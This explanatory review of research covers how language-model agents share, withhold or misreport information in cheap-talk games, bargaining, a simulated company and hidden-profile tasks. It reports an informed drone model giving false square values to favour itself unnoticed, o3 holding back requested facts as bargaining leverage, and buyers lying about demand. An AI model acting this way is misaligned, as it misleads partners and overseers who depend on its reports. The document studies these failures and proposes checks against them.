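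Using the honesty prompt instead of the payoff prompt made almost no difference. About a third of the messages came from the honesty prompt, so the models must have added the bias under that prompt too.

The models' scores fell as the bias grew, but small errors by the receiver could lower the score even if the messages revealed everything, because the measure sorts states and actions into bins 0.05 wide. A receiver whose estimates were always 0.01 too high would put a fifth of the states in the wrong bin and score only about 0.83. At a bias of 0.12, subtracting the square of the bias from the sender's loss leaves a loss of about 0.002 for the receiver, compared with 0.035 in equilibrium. Any information missing from the messages therefore did little harm to the receiver's decisions.

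### Could the models have been vaguer?

The models might have been open only because they could not work out the partition. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models that the equilibrium divides the states into intervals and gave them the correct number of intervals. In another test, they gave a number that was two too high. At a bias of 0.12, for example, they asked for four intervals, which is impossible because the first would have a length of (1 − 2.88)/4, or −0.47. The table shows how often the models named an interval from the true partition, with the range across the four biases.

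| Model | Given the correct number | Given an impossible number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four other models | almost never | almost never |

When given the correct number as a hint, the reasoning models could be very precise. At a bias of 0.04, GPT-5.5 placed two boundaries at 0.180 and 0.512, compared with the theoretical values of 0.18 and 0.51. Without the hint, no model used the partition at any bias.

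Asking for an impossible number of intervals tests whether a model checks the mathematics or just follows the instruction. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes ignored the instruction and gave the true partition. GPT-5.5 usually complied, using labels such as "Interval 9", so it may fit a partition to whatever number it is given. The formula for the boundaries is also probably in the models' training data. The test is therefore good evidence that reasoning models can produce the partition with help, but not that they could derive it from the payoffs alone.

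Misunderstanding the players' goals does not explain most of the reasoning models' restraint. When asked outside the game for the receiver's ideal action and their own, these models gave both correctly in 41 of 45 checks, compared with 39 of 60 for the other models.

### Why vagueness did not pay

The models that ignored the partition and revealed everything had smaller losses than they would have had by following it, because the fitted receiver undid any constant exaggeration. Telling models how many intervals to use raised their losses in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

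Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore conclude that the study does not show what these models would do if vagueness earned a higher payoff. This is a severe limit because, when openness earns the most, a model disposed to be open behaves the same as one that tries only to maximize its payoff.

The models did better by being open because the team fitted the receiver to each model's own messages, so the receiver in effect knew the model's rule. This made the model like Kamenica and Gentzkow's committed sender, which does best by being completely honest when losses are squared. In the Crawford–Sobel equilibrium, by contrast, the receiver's responses are fixed, and the sender can only choose among them.

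The models could not have learned any of this from experience, because they answered each prompt separately and never saw the receiver's response. The prompts also did not specify how much the receiver knew about the models' habits. The models usually named the action the sender wanted, as some of Cai and Wang's students did, which is the best message to send to a receiver that believes everything. The models may have assumed the receiver was trusting, or they may just have solved the payoff formula for their best action and reported the answer.

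### How a decoder reversed the result

The hint about intervals changed the form of the models' messages, which led Hasani Balyani and colleagues to a false conclusion that they later corrected. With the ordinary prompts, nearly all the messages were plain numbers. The decoder took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line relating those numbers to the true states. After the hint, the same model might write "Interval 7" in one message, "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" in another and a plain number in a third. The decoder extracted 7 and 0.51 from the first two and treated them as values on the same scale.

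At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the seven-interval partition correctly in 80 per cent of its messages, but the decoder detected only two intervals and measured a normalised mutual information of 0.17. The model therefore seemed to have withheld most of what the theory allows it to reveal, even though it had followed the theory closely. The team then decoded each kind of message separately, using the midpoint for a stated interval, the fitted line for a plain number and the average state for a label. Normalised mutual information rose to 0.54, close to the theoretical 0.53, and the number of detected intervals rose to six.

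The original method of counting intervals could never find more than two, however many a model used. It chose the number of intervals with the lowest score, which was the squared error left after fitting them plus a penalty of about 5.3 per interval. The total squared variation of 200 actions between 0 and 1 is only about 17, so one interval scores about 22. Two score about 15, because they remove three-quarters of the variation. Seven would score 37 even if they fit perfectly.

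The team had planned to check that the decoder recovered the state accurately when the bias was zero. The decoder passed, but the models sent plain numbers at zero bias. The prompts with the hint used only positive biases, so the check did not cover the messages that caused the trouble.

The team found the error with a simpler method. They searched each message for an interval, then checked whether that interval belonged to the theoretical partition and contained the true state. This method doesn't use a fitted decoder, so a bad fit can't distort the result. It works only for messages in a recognisable form, but researchers can use it to test whether a low information score comes from the sender withholding information or from their own failure to read the messages.

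### A drone that misreports what it sees

In the map game from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, two models each control a drone, and the informed model could gain by misleading its partner. In every round, a coordinator gives the first drone the true values of four squares, between −1 and 2 points, to pass on to the second. The second drone picks a square, then the first picks from the rest. Both models have instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own score second.

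The researchers ran the game eight times, with four rounds in each run. Of the first drone's 128 reports, 72 (56 per cent) were false. Each run had between 6 and 12 false reports out of 16.

In the first round of one published run, the squares were worth 0, 1, 2 and −1, but the informed drone reported them as 0, 2, 0 and −1. Its partner took the second square, believing it was worth 2, and the informed drone took the third, which was actually worth 2. The other three rounds went the same way, so the informed drone finished with 8 points and its partner with 4.

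The team's total of 12 was the highest possible. If the drone had reported honestly, its partner could have taken the best square each time, and the two scores would have been reversed. The lies therefore did not lower the team's score in this run, and a supervisor who saw only that score would not have noticed them. The lies were also consistent with the drone's instructions, which allowed it to favour itself as long as the team did not suffer.

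The pattern of false reports suggests that they were strategic. Eight of the 16 reports in this run were false, and in every round the drone overstated the square worth 1 and understated the one worth 2. Random errors would also have affected the squares worth 0 and −1. (A second copy of the log differs in one value and adds a ninth false report, about a square worth −1.) The partner could not have undone the distortion with a fixed correction, because the drone reported the squares worth 2 as 0, 1, 1 and −1. But the researchers published this run as an illustration, and other runs may be less clear-cut.

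It is also unclear how much of the lying the incentives caused. *Emergent Risks* attributes it to private knowledge combined with a reward for individual success, but all eight runs used the same incentives. Runs in which only the team's score counted would have shown how often the drone misreports when it has nothing to gain. This matters because *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that language models sometimes fail to share information even when sharing has no downside for them.

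### Bargaining with private information

In bargaining, a buyer has reason to conceal how much it would pay, because revealing this is likely to raise the price. In another experiment from *Emergent Risks*, a supplier that knew the buyer's maximum price captured up to 56 per cent of the possible gains from trade in one version and 68 per cent in another. But the researchers ran each condition only three times, and weaker hints about the buyer's position raised the supplier's share in one version and lowered it in the other.

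Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied private information on a larger scale. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated over a quantity and a payment. The buyer knew whether demand for its product was high or low, and the seller did not. A buyer with high demand had a reason to appear to have low demand, so that the seller would ask for less. Another language model classified each of the buyer's messages from 2,158 negotiations between copies of the same model. The table shows the average share of messages of each kind.

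| Buyer's demand | States it truthfully | Implies it truthfully | Withholds it | Claims the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 27.2% | 21.0% | 47.8% | 4.0% |
| Low | 21.3% | 30.8% | 46.5% | 1.4% |

Buyers withheld their demand in nearly half of the messages. This is weak evidence of strategy, because buyers with low demand withheld it almost as often, even though they had a reason to reveal it. False claims are clearer evidence that buyers responded to incentives, since they were rare but about three times as common when demand was high. No human readers validated the classifier's labels, so small differences deserve little weight.

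The buyers' offers often revealed what their messages left out. When buyers made the first offer, those with high demand asked for 77.8 units on average and those with low demand for 41.6. Revealing demand this way is not necessarily a mistake, because buyers with high and low demand also ask for different quantities in the equilibrium that Liang and Xu used for comparison.

The models responded less well to changes in the value of concealment. In theory, buyers with high demand should imitate those with low demand more often when waiting costs the buyer more. Instead, the share of messages in which the classifier detected this imitation fell from 17.8 per cent when both sides were patient to 9.2 per cent when the buyer was impatient.

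When Liang and Xu repeated the negotiations with numerical offers only, GPT-4o-mini kept 64 per cent of the gains as a buyer, compared with 40 per cent when it could also send messages. GPT-5-mini's share rose from 42 to 51 per cent, while that of the stronger GPT-5.2 hardly changed. The weaker models may have got worse deals because of what they said in their messages. But the sellers also lost the chance to argue, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with what the buyers disclosed.

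*Learning to Sell* (2026) cites evidence that the opening bids of standard language models tend to follow their private valuations, and so can reveal them. To stop a seller model from relying on this cue in training, the researchers set half of the buyers' opening bids at random to between 25 and 30 per cent of the list price, while the buyers' true valuations ranged from 40 to 115 per cent. In those cases the researchers, rather than the buyers, concealed the valuations.

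*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) found that successful bargainers opened far from their limits. Five leading models bargained with one another in 15,000 negotiations, with each side's limit hidden from the other. The best performer opened aggressively, then conceded enough to close the deal, and achieved both the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of agreement. A cautious model that conceded quickly did worst on both measures as a buyer. An extreme opening offer reveals less about a bargainer's limit than one close to it, but it may also work by changing what the other side expects to pay, and the tournament does not separate these effects.

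### Receivers, instructions and training

A single habit could explain both the messages in the cheap-talk game and the drone's reports. In each, the sender gave the answer that would lead a trusting receiver to the action the sender wanted. In the cheap-talk game, that answer was always the state plus a fixed amount, so it preserved the information. On the map, the drone made a mediocre square look better than a good one, which destroyed the information. The models may therefore have been equally disposed to withhold in both experiments, and seemed open in one and deceptive in the other because the tasks differed.

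The bargaining results fit this explanation less well. If a buyer with high demand expected the seller to believe it, it should nearly always have claimed low demand, but it did so in only 4 per cent of its messages. It may have expected the seller to be sceptical, or its training may have made it reluctant to lie outright about itself. Researchers could test this by describing different receivers to the same model and seeing whether its messages change.

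Whether the receiver can learn the truth seems to matter more than whether the agents meet repeatedly. The drones met four times within each run, but the second drone could not independently check the reports, so the first drone risked little credibility by lying. In Li and colleagues' study, senders lied less in repeated meetings, when the receiver remembered earlier outcomes and could retaliate.

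Instructions can change how much a model deceives, even when the change does not help it win. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language models competed in bidding tasks under prompts that either allowed deception or did not mention it. Among strong models without extended reasoning, allowing deception raised its measured frequency from 0.36 to 0.62, but the win rate fell from 0.80 to 0.66. Asking for honesty in the cheap-talk game, however, had almost no effect. A model might not classify adding its bias to a number as dishonest, whereas a prompt that permits deception mentions the behaviour explicitly.

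Training could teach models to withhold information if their rewards favoured it, but the evidence so far is mixed. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two versions of Qwen3 to imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent then brought the number of deals back up but reduced the models' share. The reward did not distinguish a sensible refusal from the acceptance of a bad deal, so the models learned mainly to agree.

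Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, studied games where players hide their roles and try to sway one another's votes. Rewarding models only for winning did not reliably teach them to play well, because it was hard to tell from the final result which of their many messages had helped. The models played better when they were also rewarded for judging other players correctly and influencing those players. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) used reinforcement learning over whole conversations to make models less deceptive.

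None of these studies trained a language model as a biased sender in a game that rewards vagueness. Condorelli and Furlan's learners had an easier task than the models in the hidden-role games, because they earned a reward after every message and could try the same few messages thousands of times. The learners fell silent only under those conditions, and a language model that gets one reward for a long conversation has much less to learn from.

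## Why do language models fail to tell teammates what they need?

The informed drone in the map game could raise its own score by misreporting what it saw. In most systems that combine several language models, the designer wants the agents to pass on whatever their partners need, and no agent gains by keeping quiet, but models still often fail to share information. Without conflicting incentives, the two remaining causes of missing information are indifference and lack of skill. An experimenter who sees only an unanswered request can't tell which is responsible.

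### Free sharing among ten agents

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, by Yadav, Black and Sourbut, describes an experiment in which agents lost nothing by sharing information. Ten copies of the same model worked for 20 rounds in a simulated company with 100 pieces of information, such as budgets and sales figures. Each agent started with its own set of pieces and always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces chosen at random. When an agent submitted a finished task, it earned $10,000 and received a new one. A public directory listed which agent held each piece. Agents could send unlimited requests and replies, and they kept a copy of whatever they sent.

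Every agent's prompt included instructions to cooperate and maximise the system's overall revenue. Sending information did not affect the sender's own earnings, so a purely selfish agent would have had no reason either to share or to withhold it. An agent that followed the instructions would always have shared.

The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, answer every request truthfully and submit each task as soon as it is ready. Collecting the pieces and submitting the task takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. When the researchers programmed agents to follow this policy, the group finished 204 on average, slightly more because agents gradually accumulated pieces they needed again.

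The team tested eight models, running each five times in normal play. They also automated each half of the exchange in turn. In one condition, a program requested every missing piece from the agents that held it, and the models decided whether to reply. In the other, the program answered every request truthfully, and the models decided what to ask for. In both conditions, the models submitted their own tasks. The table shows output as a percentage of the 204 tasks.

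| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

With automatic replies, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini all finished more than 90 per cent of the possible tasks, so they could evidently ask for information and submit their work. With automatic requests, they finished less than 20 per cent. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models understood the task but withheld information. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem, doing well when the program made requests for it but badly when it had to make them itself.

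The paper's title refers to cases such as o3, which finished far fewer tasks than the weaker o3-mini. Across all eight models, the correlation between general capability and output was 0.16. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the experiment can't show whether more capable models cooperate less.

### What the agents wrote about their choices

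In every round, each agent had to write "private thoughts", which the other agents could not see. The researchers searched 8,807 of these for phrases that suggested deliberate withholding, bargaining for leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3 per cent of o3's thoughts, 8.1 per cent of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one case, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market.

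This is the most direct evidence that a model was unwilling to share, but it has weaknesses. The search counted any use of the word "leverage", so it would have included a harmless plan to "leverage the directory". As the researchers acknowledge, the thoughts may also rationalise an agent's choices instead of determining them. The sample reply in the prompt put actions before thoughts, so an agent that copied this format chose its actions before explaining them. But agents saw their earlier thoughts in later rounds, so a written plan to hold out for a trade could have affected what they did next.

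The search flagged only 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's thoughts. The runs that produced those thoughts went poorly, averaging 27 finished tasks compared with 103 in the main experiment, but o3-mini did not describe what went wrong as a strategy.

### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes to normal play. The first spelled out the best policy in the prompt. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of a task's value. The third hid the other agents' revenues, the public system messages and the agent's own earlier thoughts, in case comparisons with other agents were making the models competitive. The table shows the change in output.

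| Model | Explicit policy | Sharing bonus | Less visible information |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78.0% | +46.8% | +26.2% |
| o3-mini | +25.3% | +19.6% | +29.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64.4% | +20.3% | +113.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +20.6% | +9.6% | +3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.4% | +1.1% | +0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |

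The bonus raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, about half of the possible total. This is how a model would respond if it could share but had lacked an incentive. However, o3 also submitted a larger share of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, 77 per cent with the bonus compared with 45 per cent without it, although the bonus did not reward submission. The bonus may have ended the haggling or simply reminded o3 to answer requests. A reminder alone clearly helped, since the explicit policy raised o3's output by 83 per cent without changing any payoffs.

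GPT-5-mini gained more from the explicit policy than from the bonus, even though the earlier test had identified it as uncooperative. The third remedy is hard to interpret because it removed several things at once, which hid the rankings that might encourage rivalry but also gave the models less to read.

### Could the agents have been overloaded?

The results for o3-mini are the hardest to explain as unwillingness. In normal play it answered 94.6 per cent of requests. When the program made the requests automatically, o3-mini had less to do, yet its output fell from 50 to 17 per cent of the possible total. Automating the requests should not have made it less willing to answer them.

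The automatic requests did give each agent more messages to handle. At the start, an agent is missing about 3.6 of the 4 pieces for each task, so ten agents with two tasks each generate about 72 requests a round, or seven for each agent to answer. As copies spread, the program sends requests for the same piece to several holders. The reported messages per task imply that a group of o3-mini agents exchanged roughly 820 messages per run with automatic requests, compared with 450 in normal play.

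When requests were sent automatically, o3-mini answered only 76.5 per cent of them. A moderate drop like this can leave many tasks unfinished, because each task needs all of its pieces. If four pieces are missing and each arrives independently, all four arrive 80 per cent of the time when each has a probability of 0.946, but only 34 per cent of the time when each has a probability of 0.765. The share of finished tasks that o3-mini submitted also fell, from 95.4 to 60.7 per cent. Unwillingness to share can't easily explain that fall, since submitting a task earns the agent money. An agent that loses track of a long list of messages might both miss requests and forget to submit.

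Automatic replies don't rule out overload either. Agents in that condition didn't have to answer anyone, so an overloaded model should also do well. The comparison therefore shows whether agents can ask, but not whether they are unwilling or overwhelmed.

The response rate is also a poor measure of withholding. If three agents hold the same piece, two of the three requests for it can go unanswered without harm. Even the programmed policy, which never withholds, had a response rate of 85 per cent in runs with 20 agents. With the explicit policy in its prompt, DeepSeek-R1 answered 57 per cent of requests but still finished 82 per cent of the possible tasks. The paper also gives two response rates, 94.6 and 70.5 per cent, for what appear to be the same o3-mini runs.

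Overload is a less convincing explanation for o3, because automating requests barely changed its response rate, which was 60 per cent in normal play and 62 per cent with automation. Together with its talk of leverage and its response to the bonus, this makes o3 the best candidate for a model that could share but would not. The evidence of such unwillingness is weak for o3-mini, and GPT-5-mini falls somewhere in between.

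Another test, with 20 agents instead of 10, gives mixed evidence of overload. The share of finished tasks that o3-mini submitted fell to 47 per cent, as expected if the agents were overloaded, but its total output was 47 per cent of the programmed policy's, close to the earlier 50 per cent. The agents chose how many requests to send in these runs, so they could limit the traffic. A more direct test would vary the number of automatic requests, or offer the sharing bonus while the program sends the requests.

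### When informing a partner has a price

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) separates understanding from willingness more cleanly, though in a game where agents give up some of their own payoff to help a partner. Two agents each choose from a set of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only an agent's partner can find out which one, by incurring a query cost k and forgoing a local task worth 0.35. The partner can then post a warning.

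In a controlled version, scripted partners guaranteed that paying for the information led the team to succeed. The agent's own gain from paying was

α − 0.35 − k,

where α is its share of the reward for success. If k is 0.10, paying benefits the agent only when its share exceeds 0.45, although the pair as a whole gains either way. Malenfant asked the models separately which choice paid them more, and all five models in this test answered correctly at least 99.7 per cent of the time.

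GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share was 0.05 below the break-even point and always paid when it was 0.05 above. Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved almost identically. Since these models knew the payoffs and could carry out the query, lack of skill can't explain their refusals. But the task made each agent's private payoff an objective, so the models were also following instructions when they refused. Fable 5 paid in 97.9 per cent of the cases where it stood to lose by doing so, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3 per cent. In some of their explanations, these two models acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first.

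The experiment measures whether an agent is willing to acquire information for someone else, which may differ from whether it is willing to share information it already has. When agents played the whole game without scripted partners, willingness to acquire information was not enough for a team to succeed. With a query cost of zero, Fable 5 made the query 56 per cent of the time, but its teams never succeeded. Teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents always made the query and succeeded 93 per cent of the time.

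### Facts that nobody mentions

An agent may also stay quiet because it doesn't realise that its partners lack what it knows. Psychologists study this in human groups with the hidden-profile task, which Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, trace to 1985 work by Garold Stasser and William Titus. In the task, every member knows some facts that favour a wrong option, and individual members hold other facts that nobody else has. The group can find the right answer only by pooling these private facts. A meta-analysis that Babu and colleagues cite found that human groups spend much more time on facts everyone already knows than on private ones.

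*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four village leaders must choose whether to evacuate to a city across a bridge, a town through a tunnel or a school on a hill. The shared facts make the hill look worst, since the school lacks privacy and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails. But each leader also knows something the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the hill, which is still accessible by road.

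GPT-4.1 generated 57 of the tasks. The researchers kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80 per cent of the time when each had all the facts, and at most 20 per cent when each had only its own facts and could not discuss them.

Across 15 models, agents chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after a group discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, with 67.1 per cent, but it scored 98.1 per cent when it had all the facts. Most tasks have three options, so random guessing would score about 33 per cent. The agents started out misled, and discussion only raised their average accuracy to roughly that level.

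People have similar trouble. On three of the tasks, groups of four people improved from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent through discussion, while people with all the facts scored 60.4 per cent. GPT-4.1 went from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent on the same tasks and scored 73.3 per cent with full information. In another hidden-profile experiment, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 32.6 per cent of unaided three-person groups agreed on the right job candidate, compared with 56.5 per cent of groups that had a language model as facilitator.

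### Why private facts stay private

To find out why the groups failed, Li and colleagues attached everything each agent knew to its first message. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models could use the facts once they had them, so the groups had failed mainly because their members did not share what they knew.

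These agents withheld information with no evident motive. They shared a goal, and nobody told them that their partners had different facts. An agent that assumes everyone has read the same briefing has little reason to repeat it. Their instructions were also to write only one or two sentences per message, which made it harder to mention everything.

Agents fail partly because they don't realise that their teammates have different information. On the three original tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed brought accuracy to 36.7 per cent. Telling them to share everything brought it to 46.7 per cent, closing about half of the gap to accuracy with full information. A more specific procedure raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks from 3.7 to 80.0 per cent without mentioning that the facts differed. Each agent had to state one or two relevant facts and a reason why the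 leading option might be wrong, then summarise the evidence before voting. Much of GPT-4.1's difficulty therefore seems to come from recommending an option before reporting the evidence.

Discussion helped less in larger groups. It raised accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents and by less than 1 point with seven. However, the larger groups worked on different tasks, with only five for each group size, so the tasks may account for some of the decline.

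Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, repeated the HiddenBench discussions with Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Their text search found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents stated only 1.7 per cent of their private facts in full, though it probably missed some paraphrases. A separate copy of the model chose correctly 35.9 per cent of the time with no notes and 89.7 per cent with all the facts. When it read the entire discussion instead, it did worse than with no notes, choosing correctly 25.6 per cent of the time.

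Asking agents to state their evidence before recommending anything raised a Llama model's accuracy from 30.8 to 55.9 per cent but had no clear effect on a Qwen model. Asking only for a full and careful reply had no clear effect on either, so short messages are unlikely to be the whole problem. Training does not necessarily stop withholding either. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), trained agents ignored their teammates less often, but the share of conversations that a judge model marked for withholding barely changed, from 18.5 to 18.7 per cent.

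Imel and colleagues also point out a limitation of HiddenBench. Its shared facts suggest a wrong answer, so a reader can do well by ignoring them. Their Qwen model scored 91 per cent with only the private facts and about 70 per cent with all the facts. A low group score therefore reflects the influence of misleading shared facts as well as the absence of private ones.

Agents can also fail when the task requires more calculation. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two agents with a shared reward design a menu, each with only part of the information about the ingredients and guests. When the guests' preferences were described in words, pairs of GPT-5.1 agents scored 56 out of 100, while a single agent with all the information scored 91. The pairs produced a valid menu in only 60 per cent of the tasks and scored zero in the rest. Their valid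 menus averaged 93, so they lost points almost entirely by failing to settle on a valid menu. The scores don't show whether the pairs failed to exchange a fact or misapplied one they received.

### Lost in the format, misread or never sent

In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) designed tasks to distinguish these possibilities. They generated cases from known probabilities, so they could calculate the best possible answer from any set of messages. They also recorded which facts reached the reader, the agent that made the final decision. They compared the reader's answers with those the same model gave when it had all the facts.

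Some message formats can't carry the information a teammate needs. Suppose one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, another knows which type arrived, and both types are equally likely. If each agent reports only the probability that the delivery matches the order, both must say 50 per cent, whatever they have seen. Those accurate reports don't help either agent work out whether the right connector arrived. The agents could settle that by telling each other which type was ordered and which arrived.

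Chu and Shen measure this loss as

Δ = H(Y | P) − H(Y | U),

where H is the remaining entropy, Y is the answer, P is the set of accurate probability reports and U is all the private evidence. Any information that everyone shares counts as known in both terms. In the connector example, the reports leave 1 bit of uncertainty and the facts leave none, so the format loses the whole bit.

Sharing only probabilities can be enough when the agents' evidence is independent once the answer is known. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be working or faulty, and three agents each read a different sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time. If all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent reports a 70 per cent chance of a fault, or odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying the three sets of odds gives 343 to 27, or a 93 per cent chance, whereas averaging the reports would give only 70 per cent. If the agents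 share some evidence, that evidence must be counted only once in the calculation.

In 60 more detailed cases about whether a product met an order's requirements, the best use of probability reports gave 44 correct answers, while sending the specifications gave 60. All three models tested scored the same. Two of them had reported every probability exactly, so the format caused those two models' errors. In another task that varied the theoretical loss, the larger Qwen model's actual loss stayed within about 0.03 bits of the prediction.

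A reader can also fail when the message is complete. In one test, the reader received an entire table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries in a compressed code and had to look up one of them. The larger Qwen model answered 22 of 25 cases correctly. It answered all 25 correctly when given the same messages and a reasoning limit eight times as high.

Other failures came from facts that the agents never sent. When agents took turns discussing the product specifications, the two Qwen models made 10 and 7 errors in 60 cases. Every error followed the omission of a relevant fact, and the same model answered each of those cases correctly when it had all the facts. The rules contributed to these omissions. They gave the first speaker a budget of 21 tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, and advised it to send at most two facts, although its three relevant facts would have fitted into 19 tokens.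 An observer who saw the transcript but not the rules might have concluded that the agent was withholding the third fact.

Sometimes the sender can't know what is relevant until its partner asks. In another task, one agent knew an error code and another held a manual with 16 or 64 entries. With a limit of 64 tokens, a program that sent as many entries as would fit led to 74 correct answers in 100. Language models that chose entries without knowing the code did slightly worse, with 66 and 69, partly because they sent fewer entries than the limit allowed. When the first agent began by stating the code, both Qwen models answered all 100 correctly.

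Asking first works only if the agent asks. A small Gemma model failed to pass on the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, usually by sending an empty message, and answered 35 cases correctly. The answer was correct in all 16 cases where both the code and the right entry reached the reader. The agents had no conflict of interest, so a lack of skill is the most likely explanation, but the message records can't confirm it because they show which fact was missing but not why the agent left it out.

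## How should systems of several language models be designed in this light?

A designer has to find out whether an agent gains by hiding what it knows, has no incentive either way, or doesn't know how to be useful, because a remedy for one cause may not work for another. Paying o3 to share facts nearly tripled its output in the simulated company, but a bonus would hardly have helped the small Gemma model that kept sending empty messages. Agents that work for different people raise a further problem, because some of what they know should stay private.

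### Where an agent gains by hiding something

The simplest remedy is to remove the gain from withholding information. If the instructions in the map game had mentioned only the team's score, the informed drone would have had no reason to keep the best squares for itself. Aligning rewards is harder when agents serve different owners, and the experiments with priced advice showed that an informed agent may charge most of what its information is worth.

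Checkable evidence helps even if the conflict remains. In the drone game, 56 per cent of the reports were false. If the partner could check one report at random in each round, it would have about a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one false report over four rounds (1 − 0.44⁴). In other systems, an agent can pass on the original file, test log or database record instead of a summary. It can still leave records out, but it can't misdescribe the ones it sends.

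Receivers also need to know what the sender could have known. An agent can hide bad news by seeming uninformed, unless the system shows its partner which files it opened and which tests it ran. Silence about one of them then becomes suspicious, as in the unravelling argument. Suppose one agent tests code and another decides whether to release it. If the log shows twelve tests and the report mentions eleven, the second agent can ask about the missing one. But it may not notice the gap, since people in the experiment by Jin and colleagues trusted silence too much. A simple program should therefore compare the log with the report.

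Such a log works only if an agent faces consequences for not answering. The simulated company had a public directory of who held each fact, and o3 still ignored 40 per cent of the requests it received.

### Where an agent has no stake

An indifferent agent needs either an explicit duty to share information or a small reward for sharing it, and both raised o3's output. A duty is easier to enforce if it specifies an event that a program can check, such as answering every request by the next round, instead of requiring the agent to be "cooperative", which a program can't check.

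A flat reward for each fact sent values a useless fact as much as a decisive one. If there is no penalty for sending messages, the agent maximizes its reward by sending everything to everyone, which could overload its partners. A better reward would depend on how much the receiver learns.

### Rewarding messages for what they teach

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* describes a reward of this kind, in a training method called CoSIR. Two to four copies of a model must choose the best of four options. Each option has five ratings of −1, 0 or 1, and the highest total wins. Each agent sees only part of the table. From what each agent has seen and heard, a program calculates the probability Pᵢ that an ideal reasoner in its position would give to the correct option. The team's surprisal is

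Φ = −Σ log₂ Pᵢ,

where the sum runs over the agents. A statement earns roughly the amount by which it lowers Φ. Suppose a rating raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners. Each listener's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so the statement is worth 2 bits, before a reduction that allows for missed messages. Telling listeners what they already know is worth nothing, and every statement has a small cost.

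Agents also earn rewards for asking useful questions and for using the answers correctly. They lose reward if they invent ratings or ignore requests they could answer.

The researchers trained three small models this way, then tested them on seven other tasks without these rewards. The table gives the results for the hidden-profile tasks in HiddenBench, along with the models' results when training rewarded only the team's final result.

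| Model | Accuracy before / after CoSIR | Accuracy after result-only training | Private facts stated before / after CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.2% / 75.0% | 67.3% | 68.5% / 74.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.6% / 71.9% | 66.5% | 24.5% / 33.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.9% / 40.0% | 41.2% | 9.9% / 15.3% |

For the two Qwen models, rewarding individual messages worked better than rewarding only the result, probably because a single reward at the end does little to show which messages helped. CoSIR combines an incentive with practice, so the gains don't show which of the two the models had lacked. It also requires a task where a program has the right answer and can calculate what each fact is worth, and few real tasks are like that.

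More disclosure did not always mean better decisions. Before training, Qwen3-4B stated about a third as many of its private facts as Qwen3-8B, yet the two models were almost equally accurate.

### Why the judged rate of withholding didn't move

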